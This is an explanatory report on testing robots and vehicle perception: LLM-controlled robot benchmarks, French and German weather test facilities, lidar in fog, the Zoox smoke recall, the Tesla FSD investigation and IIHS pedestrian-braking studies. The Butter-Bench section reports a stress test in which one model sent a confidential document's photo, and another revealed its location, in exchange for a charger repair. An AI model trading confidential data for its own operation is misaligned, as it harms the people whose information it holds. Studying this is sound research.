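In Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test from November 2026, nine models attempted 16 complete jobs in settings such as cafés and warehouses. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs when it could move a camera and free-floating grippers. Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. None of the models completed any jobs when they had to control a simulated two-armed robot with ordinary limits on its movement.

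### Embodied First Exam: hidden state and resets

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures several of these difficulties separately. Its benchmark has 1,156 simulated tasks, from untying knots to playing badminton, on 47 robots. The paper tests eight agents, each a language model in a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. An agent can steer the robot directly, write a program or train a policy. Most tasks come in two or three settings that share the same starting scene and definition of success.

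| | Privileged | Standard | Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Exact state of every object | Camera images, depth and joint readings | Same as Standard |
| Resets | Unlimited | None, unless the task grants a few | Same as Standard |
| While the model thinks | The simulation waits | The simulation waits | The simulation keeps running |
| Graded result | Usually a recorded movement, replayed in a fresh simulation | The attempt itself | The attempt itself |

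The main results cover 456 hard tasks, 391 of which have both a Privileged and a Standard version. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, solved 303 of the 391 (77%) in the Privileged setting and 116 (30%) in the Standard setting. Wang and colleagues left out tasks that they judged easy or that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved, so neither figure is a success rate for robot tasks in general.

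To find the cause of the drop, they retested GPT-6 Astra on the Standard interface with a query for the exact state of every object, unlimited resets with the option to save and restore states, or both. In these runs, 50 of the 391 tasks ran in real time, so the baseline is 28% rather than 30%.

| Interface | All 391 tasks | The 50 real-time tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 30% |
| With exact object states | 45% | 38% |
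| With resets and saved states | 53% | 64% |
| With both | 68% | 80% |
| Privileged | 77% | 84% |

On all 391 tasks, object states alone add 17 percentage points, resets alone add 25, and the two together add 40, so the effects are nearly independent. The remaining 9 points may come from other features of the Privileged setting, such as planning tools and the ability to advance the physics one step at a time. Another run, which only hid the message announcing success, scored 31%, so differences of two or three points mean little.

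Besides providing extra attempts, resets let the agent save the scene just before a difficult step and repeat that step until it worked. In the run with resets, only 14% of the successes came in the first episode, while 66% came in an episode that began from a saved state. In a laboratory, a person can put a cup back on its mark but can't restore a half-threaded rope to exactly the same position.

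Some mistakes also end the attempt. In one task, a two-armed robot on wheels had to carry three sheets of plywood indoors. With Privileged access, Claude Opus 5.5 tried out each stage in a copy of the simulation, where it could reset after a fall, and passed. In the Standard setting, it picked up two sheets, then drove backwards and sideways without checking the camera, and the robot hit a kerb and tipped over.

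Exact object states help with some steps much more than others. Wang and colleagues examined 91 of GPT-6 Astra's failures at steps that need a tight fit or an exact path. In the run that only hid the success message, the model solved 19% of these tasks, which is a rough measure of what a second attempt achieves. Exact states raised this only to 21%, but resets raised it to 36%. At coarser steps, such as putting something in a container, the model solved 34% of the failed tasks with exact states, compared with 14% on the second attempt. Better cameras would therefore probably help a robot more with finding and collecting parts than with assembling them. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to fit a fan's front guard while holding it at least 36 degrees off the axis, although the fit allows only 5.

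The Privileged scores greatly overstated the success rates, but they put the eight agents in nearly the same order as the Standard scores (the rank correlation is 0.93). They also partly predicted where attempts would fail. Excluding tasks where most attempts failed at the first step in both settings, the most common point of failure was the same in 57% of the remaining tasks, compared with 9% by chance.

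### When the clock keeps running

The Standard setting pauses the simulation while the model computes its next action, as SO-101 Bench does, so even a ball in the air stops. Of the 54 tasks with both a Standard and a Realtime version, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with pauses and 17 without. Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 15 to 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 10 to 4. Each model had one attempt per task, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but all three solved fewer tasks without pauses.

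The agents also changed their methods. In 61% of a sample of Standard attempts, the agent sent one short group of movements at a time and looked at the result before choosing the next. In Realtime, 97% of attempts relied on a program. GPT-6 Astra won a badminton match 11–4 with a program that tracked the shuttlecock and swung the racket, and it revised the program whenever play paused. A Standard score may therefore reflect a method that the agent would have to abandon once its surroundings move. Even Realtime can be easier than controlling a real robot, because the benchmark slows down simulations that take a lot of computing, which gives the model more time to think.

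### Butter-Bench: an early test in a real office

The AI company Andon Labs had tested language models on a physical robot a year earlier. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The robot's own software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance. The language model called tools to drive, turn, take photos, view a map, go to a point on it, exchange messages with people and return to the charger.

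The tasks were to deliver butter in an office and to complete five parts of that job separately. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people, who didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand, controlled the robot through a web page with the same tools as the models.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
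| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most 4 metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the models, 40%, while people averaged 95%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 58%. That range includes GPT-5's score of 30%. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about the physical world, scored only 27%.

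Some failures came from moving the robot. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified a paper bag as the likely location of the butter, but it turned the robot too far while trying to get a better view, lost track of its direction and ended the attempt. A test with a single photograph would probably have recorded a correct answer. The same model reached the kitchen in 60% of its attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through the walls until, after enough failed moves, the robot had drifted around the corner.

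The most worrying failures happened outside the scored tasks. During testing, a model drove the robot down stairs because its instructions didn't say that the robot had wheels. After the researchers added this, the model began to avoid stairs, but it often couldn't distinguish them from ramps. In one case it approached stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the movement and drove off the edge.

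Another time, the robot's battery was running out and the charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of dramatic text about its failure to dock, including a mock musical. The researchers couldn't reproduce this with newer models, but it gave them the idea for a test. They made models believe that the battery was low and the charger was broken, then offered to repair the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 didn't send a picture but revealed where the laptop was.

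The models tested in Butter-Bench are now more than a year old, and later models can do more. In September 2026, three researchers let GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones in a car park, with a person ready to brake. The Romanian site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină* that only Astra finished the roughly 150-metre course, on its second try and at an average of 1.5 kilometres per hour. The main difficulty was again judging space from images. Grok's explanation for one failed attempt was that the camera angle had made the car look narrower than it was.

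### A simulated humanoid and the missing real one

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well language models could control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot by writing code. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. There were ten tasks, so each model had 100 scored episodes.

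GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the nine models, with 61 successes, but its results varied widely between tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports that every model earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, and that Astra also earned them on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If full marks means ten successes out of ten, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher episodes. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once despite knowing that it was fragile.

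A separate controller keeps the humanoid balanced, so the score is little evidence of whether the language model could keep it upright. Balance was a problem in Embodied First Exam, where GPT-6 Astra had packed four foods into a lunch box when its robot tipped over on the way to the fridge. Grasping may also be harder or easier in the simulator than with real fingers, just as one of SimFoundry's twins apparently made a drawer too hard to open. Ten scenes per task also don't test how the robot performs after months of use, when its joints are worn and its cameras are dirty.

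Only matching trials on a real G1 could show how far off the 61% is. Artificial Analysis had previewed a test with physical robot arms a month earlier, but a score on a different machine doesn't provide that comparison. *The Trinity* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, pairs episodes on a real G1 with episodes in a simulated copy of the same rooms. In one example, the robot was supposed to walk up to a desk but reached out too early in both settings. In another, a different robot searching for a cube under paper cups moved the wrong cups and reported that there was no cube, again in both settings. The simulations reproduced these kinds of failure, but a few examples can't establish how often they occur.

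Wang and colleagues also tested two of their agents on a real arm, which had to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. Each agent had eight trials. GPT-6 Astra got further than Claude Opus 5.5 every time, and it reached the end of the wire in its last two trials. The two ranked in the same order in simulation, but with only two agents, a random ranking would match half the time.

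## Laboratory rooms that control light, weather and terrain

Most robot laboratories try to keep the light, temperature and floor constant so that these don't distort comparisons between policies. Some test facilities vary them on purpose. Their operators tilt the floor, chill the air or fill a tunnel with fog, and can recreate nearly the same conditions the next day. A robot can then fail because of effects that a simulator's developers left out, such as a motor stiffening in the cold.

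### LE.IA: a simulator, a projected world and an obstacle course

LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, does this at its LE.IA facility. agrifoodTEF's *Laboratory of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (LE.IA)* lists home-assistance robots, smart cameras and intervention robots among the systems it can test. LE.IA has three platforms, called Simulation, Immersion and Action. According to DirectIndustry (2024), LNE launched Simulation in 2023 and inaugurated Immersion in May 2024, and Action was still to come. The table gives examples of faults that each platform could reveal or miss.

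| Platform | What is real | A fault it could show | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | A planner that gets stuck in a narrow passage | A loose wheel or an overheating processor |
| Immersion | The robot's computer and motors, and usually its camera | A reaction that comes too late because the computer is slow | A wheel slipping in mud |
| Action | The whole robot and whatever it touches | A gripper that can't turn a stiff valve | Damage from months of use |

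On its Simulation platform, LNE runs the customer's software in programs such as Isaac Sim, CARLA and Gazebo. agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Simulation* describes adjustable textures, lighting and shadows, along with models of collisions and heat. This platform covers the most situations, but LNE points out that the test evaluates only the algorithm if the robot is also simulated.

Immersion puts a real robot in front of a simulated scene. agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Immersion* describes a projection on a 300-degree screen, an instrumented conveyor belt and a motion-capture system. When the robot drives forward, the belt and the motion capture measure its movement. The simulator moves the robot's digital twin by the same amount and redraws the scene, which the robot's camera then films. The test is therefore closed-loop, and it uses the robot's real lens, computer and motors. If the computer takes 0.3 seconds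 longer than its designers expected, a robot moving at one metre per second will be 30 centimetres closer to an obstacle when it starts to brake.

The projection works for a single camera, but not for sensors that measure distance. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. If the screen is three metres away, every pulse returns after 20 nanoseconds and the lidar detects a curved wall, even where the picture shows a pedestrian 20 metres away. A pulse reflected by a real pedestrian at that distance would take 133 nanoseconds. A depth camera that compares two views, or projects its own pattern of light, would also measure the distance to the screen.

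LNE can avoid this problem by feeding the robot simulated readings in place of its own lidar, depth camera, sonar or GPS. The robot then receives the right distances, but the test bypasses the real sensor and would miss a fault such as a scratched lidar window. A projected sun is also far dimmer than the real one and can't dazzle a camera in the same way.

Action tests robots on physical equipment, without projected scenery. agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Action* lists a climate chamber for different temperatures, tracking cameras, rough terrain, mazes, handles and valves. A robot can therefore tip over or lose its grip for purely physical reasons. However, each module covers only a few conditions, and LNE has to build it before testing can start. LNE's *LE.IA*, part of its 2023 annual report, presents the three platforms as different trade-offs between covering many situations and reproducing them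 realistically, with Immersion as the best compromise.

European start-ups and small or medium-sized firms that already have a prototype can use such facilities at a discount, through a network that the European Union and its member states co-finance. The network covers four sectors: farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities. LNE coordinates the French partners in three of them. Some of the network's services help companies prepare for the EU's AI Act.

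LNE also coordinated METRICS, a European project that tested more than fifty robots in competitions. Its method combines tests of single components with tests of whole tasks. In the farming competitions, for example, robots had to identify plant species and then weed a field. LNE recommends using both kinds of test independently, because a robot whose components all work may still fail when they have to work together.

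### From repeated trials to a reliability claim

The movement and manipulation modules in Action follow standards from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST has developed many test methods for robots that search collapsed buildings or handle bombs, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes them. Each method specifies an apparatus that any laboratory can build, such as a staircase, a set of crossing ramps or a bed of wooden blocks. It also defines what counts as a successful repetition, such as crossing the ramps and returning without tipping over.

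To turn repetitions into a claim, the tester chooses a reliability to demonstrate and a level of confidence. Suppose both are 80%. The tester then needs a result that a robot with a true success rate of only 80% would achieve at most 20% of the time. For a robot with success rate *R*, the chance of no more than *k* failures in *n* independent repetitions is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(1-R)^i R^{\,n-i}$$

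A robot with a true success rate of 80% (*R* = 0.8) has a 10.7% chance of no failures in 10 repetitions, a 6.9% chance of at most one in 20, and a 12.3% chance of at most three in 30. Any of these results supports the claim. One failure in 10 doesn't, because the same robot would do at least that well 37.6% of the time. A tester could even plan to start with 10 repetitions and extend the test to 20 and then 30 if the robot doesn't pass. A robot with a true rate of 80% would pass at one of the three stages 19.5% of the time, which is just within the limit.

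Reliability of 80% is a modest claim, and demonstrating 99% reliability with 80% confidence takes 161 repetitions without a failure. The result applies only to the apparatus tested and, if a person steers the robot by remote control, to that operator. Fixed blocks, for example, don't shift under a robot's weight as rubble does. Standard obstacles are more useful for ranking robots, because laboratories with the same ramps can compare their results directly.

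### How fog weakens a lidar signal

Weather is harder to standardise than a ramp. Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin (2020) explain in *Fog Classification by Their Droplet Size Distributions* that natural fog is unpredictable and the densest fogs are rare. They work at Cerema, a French state agency that has offered researchers artificial fog in Clermont-Ferrand since 1984.

The usual measure of fog is its visibility, *V*, the distance over which a narrow beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. The extinction coefficient, written β, describes how quickly the fog removes light from the beam. In uniform fog, the share of light left after a distance *d* is

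$$e^{-\beta d}$$

Setting this to 0.05 at the distance *V* gives

$$\beta = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{V} \approx \frac{3}{V}$$

The 3 is the same as in the rule of three, because both come from the logarithm of 5%. At a visibility of 50 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way to the target and once on the way back. From a target 50 metres away, the share that survives is therefore

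$$e^{-2 \times 0.06 \times 50} = e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$$

or 0.25% of the signal in clear air. The table gives the share for other distances and visibilities.

| Visibility | Target at 10 m | Target at 25 m | Target at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 100 m | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 30% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 20 m | 5% | 0.06% | 0.00003% |

Even in clear air, the signal from a large target falls with the square of the distance, and poor visibility weakens it further. A lidar that can only just detect a car at 200 metres in clear air would lose it beyond about 31 metres when visibility is 50 metres. A laser ten times as powerful would extend that range only to 44 metres. At 80 kilometres per hour, a car that reacts in half a second and then brakes firmly needs about 46 metres to stop.

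These figures are approximate because visibility is defined for visible light, while lidars use infrared. They also leave out the light that fog reflects back to the sensor, which can look like a nearby object.

Fog affects radar much less than it affects cameras and lidar. *FogDrive* (2026) adds computed fog to the camera and lidar data of a simulated driving dataset but leaves the radar data unchanged. It explains that a car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, far too small to weaken the signal noticeably. A review, *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), finds that fog and smoke affect lidar most and lower the contrast of camera images, and it recommends using radar to compensate.

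This physics is a fairly reliable basis for ranking the sensors by their resistance to fog, but not for predicting when a program will stop recognising a pedestrian in a grey image, because that also depends on how developers trained the program.

### Tests in the fog tunnel

Cerema's chamber, the PAVIN platform, is 31 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2.3 metres high. Nozzles spray water at high pressure while an instrument measures visibility across the chamber. Operators adjust the spray to hold visibility at a chosen value between 10 and 100 metres. Half of the chamber is a greenhouse, which operators can cover to simulate night during the day.

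In one lidar experiment that Duthon and colleagues describe, researchers placed road objects at various distances in a chamber and filled it with dense fog. As the fog cleared and visibility rose from 10 to 400 metres, they recorded the minimum visibility at which the lidar could detect each object. This limit depended on the object's distance and how well it reflected the laser. The researchers then trained a model to predict the limit, so that a car could adapt its driving to how far away its lidar can detect objects in the fog.

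Results for one lidar may not apply to another. *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (2021) compares four lidar designs in artificial rain and fog, using a target of known reflectance, and reports that results differed between sensors.

More recent work has added shared data recorded in measured weather. *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Fadl, Schön and colleagues, 2025) describes camera and lidar data recorded in fog and rain of known intensity at CARISSMA, an indoor facility in Ingolstadt, Germany. *Sensor Calibration and Data Analysis of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Behret, Kushtanova and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the weather degraded the data by counting the lidar points that still fell on a target. For images, it uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, which tends to fall as fog turns a picture uniformly grey.

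*Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (2023) gives the most detailed numbers on whole pedestrians. The researchers filmed 100 people in the Cerema chamber, in clear air and in fog with a visibility of 23 or 10 metres. They then ran YOLOv3, a widely used object-detection program, on more than 280,000 images. The program's score combines the share of real pedestrians it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

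| Pedestrians | Clear air | Visibility 23 m | Visibility 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Carrying nothing that changes their outline | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Carrying something large, such as an open umbrella | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The score hardly drops in the thinner fog but falls sharply in the denser fog. This fits the exponential formula, by which a pedestrian 15 metres away keeps about 14% of their contrast when visibility is 23 metres but only 1% when it is 10 metres. Someone who tested only the thinner fog could easily conclude that the program copes well with fog in general. The researchers consider fog with 10-metre visibility too dense for ordinary cameras and suggest looking for the visibility between 10 and 23 metres at which detection becomes unreliable. A thermal camera could still capture the background in the dense fog.

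Large objects lowered the score by 0.10 even in clear air, while the thinner fog lowered it by only 0.04 for pedestrians with an ordinary outline. A test that varied the weather but always used the same person would have missed this effect.

The score is also less reliable when fewer people are tested. The researchers repeatedly drew small groups from their 100 pedestrians and recalculated the score in the thinner fog, this time requiring the program to outline each person more exactly. The score typically varied by about 30% of its value with two people per group and about 10% with 15. Standard track tests of automatic braking use a single type of dummy, and the researchers argue that this calls the tests' protocols into question.

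Small changes in fog density also affected the score. By the same stricter measure, it was 15% lower at a visibility of 19 to 21 metres than at 23 metres, and 9% higher at 24 to 26 metres. A laboratory that doesn't record the visibility for each image could mistake the effect of slightly thinner fog for an improvement in the detector.

### Sprayed, natural and computed fog

Two fogs in which a human driver sees equally far can have droplets of very different sizes, and an infrared sensor might not detect objects equally far away in both. Cerema makes one fog from tap water, with droplets mostly around 0.5 to 1 micrometre across, and another from demineralised water that also contains droplets of 7 to 10 micrometres. Duthon and colleagues compared more than 12,000 measurements of these fogs with natural ones. Both types fall within the natural range but don't cover all of it, and they lack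 larger droplets.

The chamber fogs resemble those that form inland when the ground cools overnight. Sea fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a colder surface, often has larger droplets. Duthon and colleagues' instrument could not measure droplets above 17 thousandths of a millimetre. In one common model of sea fog, droplets below that size account for less than a tenth of the light that the fog scatters or absorbs, so their comparison hardly applies to sea fog. San Francisco, where several companies run robotaxis, gets much of its fog from the sea.

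Chamber fog is also more even than outdoor fog, which may hide the lower half of a parked car and leave its roof clear. *Fog-FWL* (2026) imitated this unevenness by using a fog machine to put a cloud between a lidar and several vehicles. It compared the strength of each reflection with and without the fog, and classed a recording as hard if, on average, less than 40% of the strength remained. In the hard recordings, parts of the vehicles tended to disappear from the lidar data, a problem that a program trained only in uniform fog would not have encountered.

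The chamber's length sets another limit. Operators can reduce the contrast of a pedestrian 30 metres away to 5% by lowering the visibility to 30 metres. On a road with a visibility of 150 metres, a pedestrian 150 metres away has the same contrast but appears only a fifth as tall in the image. Dense fog in a short chamber is therefore an imperfect substitute for thin fog on a motorway. Testers need longer sites for such distances. *Test Sites* lists target distances of up to 109 metres at CARISSMA's outdoor ground. In 2024 Cerema completed a larger chamber with a more stable temperature and more uniform lighting.

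A large natural raindrop lands at about 9 metres per second, but a drop falling from rest under a 2.3-metre ceiling can't exceed 6.7, so the nozzles have to shoot it downwards. PAVIN's operators calibrate the size and speed of the drops as well as the intensity of the rain. The facility doesn't reproduce the spray behind a lorry or the flooded roads that later led to a Waymo recall.

Computed fog avoids the tunnel altogether. A program takes a clear image and, for each pixel, estimates the distance *d* to whatever the pixel shows. It then mixes the original brightness *J* with the brightness of the fog *A*:

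$$J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

To test this, the PAVIN researchers added fog by computer to their clear images of pedestrians, using the visibility recorded in the chamber. The detector scored 0.50 with computed fog and 0.56 with sprayed fog, so the computed fog was somewhat too harsh. The researchers suspect their value of *A*, which they had estimated from the brightest tenth of the pixels. The error of about 11% is small compared with the drop in score in dense fog, but it is larger than the gap between many competing detectors.

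*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) finds no established standard for simulating fog for lidar. One of the simpler models it describes was designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber. Matching those measurements wouldn't show that the model is accurate for sea fog or at 100 metres.

Comparing computed fog with natural fog is even harder, because recordings from real roads rarely include a visibility measurement. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) therefore uses computed fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres. These tests can show the density at which detection starts to fail, but not whether real fog of the same density would have the same effect.

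### A robotaxi drives into smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi met heavy smoke from a fire that emergency crews were fighting. No traffic cones closed off the scene. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out, and the crews then put cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

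Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its affected cars because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. Zoox did not have a fix ready when it first filed the recall on 8 July, and NHTSA recorded a temporary measure to keep the cars away from active fires. The company released the new software a week later, 25 days after the event.

The filing gives no cause, so it's unclear whether the sensors couldn't detect objects through the smoke or the software failed to treat the smoke as a reason to stop, and different tests could have helped in each case. A chamber could have shown whether lidar and cameras lose sight of a fire engine behind smoke, and *Fog-FWL*'s patchy fog is closer to a plume than an evenly filled tunnel is. But the car also carries radar, and detecting the fire engine would not have been enough. The car also had to recognise an emergency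 scene that had no cones and choose another route. A fog chamber with a stationary sensor doesn't test that whole task.

Zoox reported that it had experienced no other event of this kind. One event is enough to identify a kind of failure, but it gives only a very rough idea of the rate, especially as the filing doesn't include how often the cars had encountered heavy smoke without trouble. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* reports that earlier in July NHTSA had also published a letter demanding that robotaxi companies stop their cars from interfering in emergencies.

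### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US investigation of Tesla concerns a different failure in poor visibility, in which a system may not detect that its cameras are impaired. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar to rely only on cameras. It also developed a degradation detection system, meant to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

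NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

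NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla had begun work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also said publicly that a newer way of processing camera data eliminates the loss of vision from glare. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the improved system or which cars had it.

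A pedestrian detector's score in fog would not show whether the system warns the driver before it fails. Two cars could stop detecting a pedestrian at the same visibility, but one might warn its driver well beforehand and the other not at all. To compare them, a tester could gradually thicken the fog in a chamber and record the visibility at which each system warns the driver and the visibility at which it stops detecting the target. The warning should come well before detection fails.

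Even this test couldn't reproduce the surprise of driving into a sudden bank of fog, because a car at 90 kilometres per hour covers the full length of Cerema's chamber in 1.2 seconds, and the driver needs several seconds to look up and take control. Reproducing glare would take a lamp far stronger than a projector. A warning also has to be rare enough that drivers don't learn to ignore it, and noticeable enough that they react. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), an update in 2024 changed one of the relevant alerts from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asked Tesla why, and whether it had studied the effect on drivers.

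In the same letter, from July 2026, NHTSA asks for many of the measurements that a fog chamber can produce, including the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the fog density and the results of any related tests and simulations, if Tesla has them. If Tesla supplies these, investigators will be able to compare test results with the nine crashes for the first time in this case.

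The letter also asks for the miles driven each month with FSD switched on, which are needed to calculate a rate from the nine crashes. The number of cars can't be used instead, since many owners don't use the system and most miles are driven in good visibility. Total mileage won't be enough either unless Tesla can separate out the miles driven in fog, dust or glare. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly.

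Tesla's answer about detection distances was due on 12 August. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to provide several other answers, including those on its tests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as open in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

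## Automatic braking for pedestrians: track tests and crash records

Researchers can learn much more from crash records about automatic emergency braking than about Tesla's system in fog. For several years manufacturers sold many models both with and without automatic braking, so researchers can compare otherwise similar cars. The pedestrian version uses cameras, radar or both to detect a person ahead, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, began rating these systems on a test track in 2019.

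### A dummy in daylight

Under IIHS's *Pedestrian Autonomous Emergency Braking Test Protocol (Version II)* (2019), a driver approaches a dummy at a steady speed without touching the brake. The car makes five runs at each test speed.

| Scenario | What the dummy does | Car's speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing | Walks across from the right at 5 km/h | 20 and 40 km/h (12 and 25 mph) |
| Child crossing | Comes out from behind a parked car and an SUV at 5 km/h | 20 and 40 km/h |
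| Adult in the lane | Stands near the edge of the lane, facing away | 40 and 60 km/h (25 and 37 mph) |

IIHS's head of active safety testing called the child dummy the toughest, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *Latest safety tech on vehicles aims to protect pedestrians*. The dummy takes about 1.5 seconds to get from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of the lane. When it emerges, a car doing 40 km/h is 16 metres away and needs about 8 metres to stop under firm braking. The system therefore has roughly three quarters of a second to detect the dummy and apply the brakes.

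Points depend on how much speed the car loses on average before it reaches the dummy. Stopping from 40 km/h earns 2 points and from 60 km/h earns 3, with an extra point for a warning at least 2.1 seconds before impact in the fastest test. The two crossing scenarios count for 70% of the total. The maximum is 6, and a car needs 5 for the top rating, "superior", 3 for "advanced" and 1 for "basic". Suppose a car avoids the dummy in every other test but doesn't brake at all at 60 km/h, and only warns the driver in time. Its score is

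$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times (2 + 1) = 5.1$$

which is still superior.

The protocol also specifies a dry, straight, flat road and at least 2,000 lux of light, a hundred times what US federal guidance recommends for a crosswalk at night. IIHS doesn't test in rain, snow, fog or smoke, or when the car would face a low sun.

### Estimating how many crashes the system prevented

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, examined what the systems had done on real roads. Jessica Cicchino is IIHS's vice president of research, so the institute was checking technology that it had itself promoted. IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked NHTSA to require braking that works in the dark, includes the full study. (HLDI, the Highway Loss Data Institute, is a sister organisation that collects insurance data.)

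The study covers 1,483 police-reported pedestrian crashes in 18 states between 2017 and 2020, all involving models on which the system was optional. Hondas and Subarus account for more than two thirds of the crashes, so the results mostly describe those two makes.

Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, and cars without it had 41.6. That is a difference of 42%, but some of it could come from the drivers or the models. Cicchino's first method, a Poisson regression, estimates the system's effect separately from these other influences:

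$$\log(\text{expected crashes}) = \log(\text{insured years}) + b \times \text{AEB} + \text{other factors}$$

In the regression, the variable AEB is 1 for cars with automatic emergency braking and 0 for cars without it. The regression also accounts for the driver's age and gender, the state, the year, the car's model and the quality of its headlights. If $b$ is the coefficient of AEB, the system multiplies the pedestrian crash rate by $e^b$. The estimate of $e^b$ was 0.73, so the rate was 27% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 14% to 38%). The rate of crashes that injured a pedestrian was 30% lower.

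Insured years don't reveal how far people drove, or how much of it was at night. The second method, quasi-induced exposure, uses another type of crash to estimate this. A system that brakes for pedestrians should make little difference to how often other drivers run into the back of the car, so those collisions indicate how much, and where, people drive it. If cars with the system had 60 pedestrian crashes and 4,000 hits from behind, and cars without it had 100 and 5,000, the odds ratio would be

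$$\frac{60/4{,}000}{100/5{,}000} = \frac{0.015}{0.020} = 0.75$$

or a 25% reduction. These counts are invented, but Cicchino's real estimate was also 25%, with an interval of 5% to 41%. It came from 646 pedestrian crashes and 32,050 hits from behind, and it adjusted for lighting, speed limit and turning as well. For injury crashes the reduction was 29%.

The second method would exaggerate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more cars to be hit from behind. The first method doesn't have that weakness, and the two estimates are close. However, both estimates could include some of the effect of headlights that switch to high beam automatically. More than 70% of the crashed cars with automatic braking also had these headlights, while most of the crashed cars without it didn't. The headlights can't explain the benefit in daylight, but they may have inflated the estimated benefit on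 lit streets at night.

### Where the benefit disappeared

Cicchino used the second method to estimate the effect in different conditions. The last column compares each condition with the daytime track test.

| Condition | Change in odds of a pedestrian crash | 95% interval | In the track test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% | Yes |
| Dawn, dusk, or night with street lighting | −33% | −56% to +1% | No |
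| Night without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% | No |
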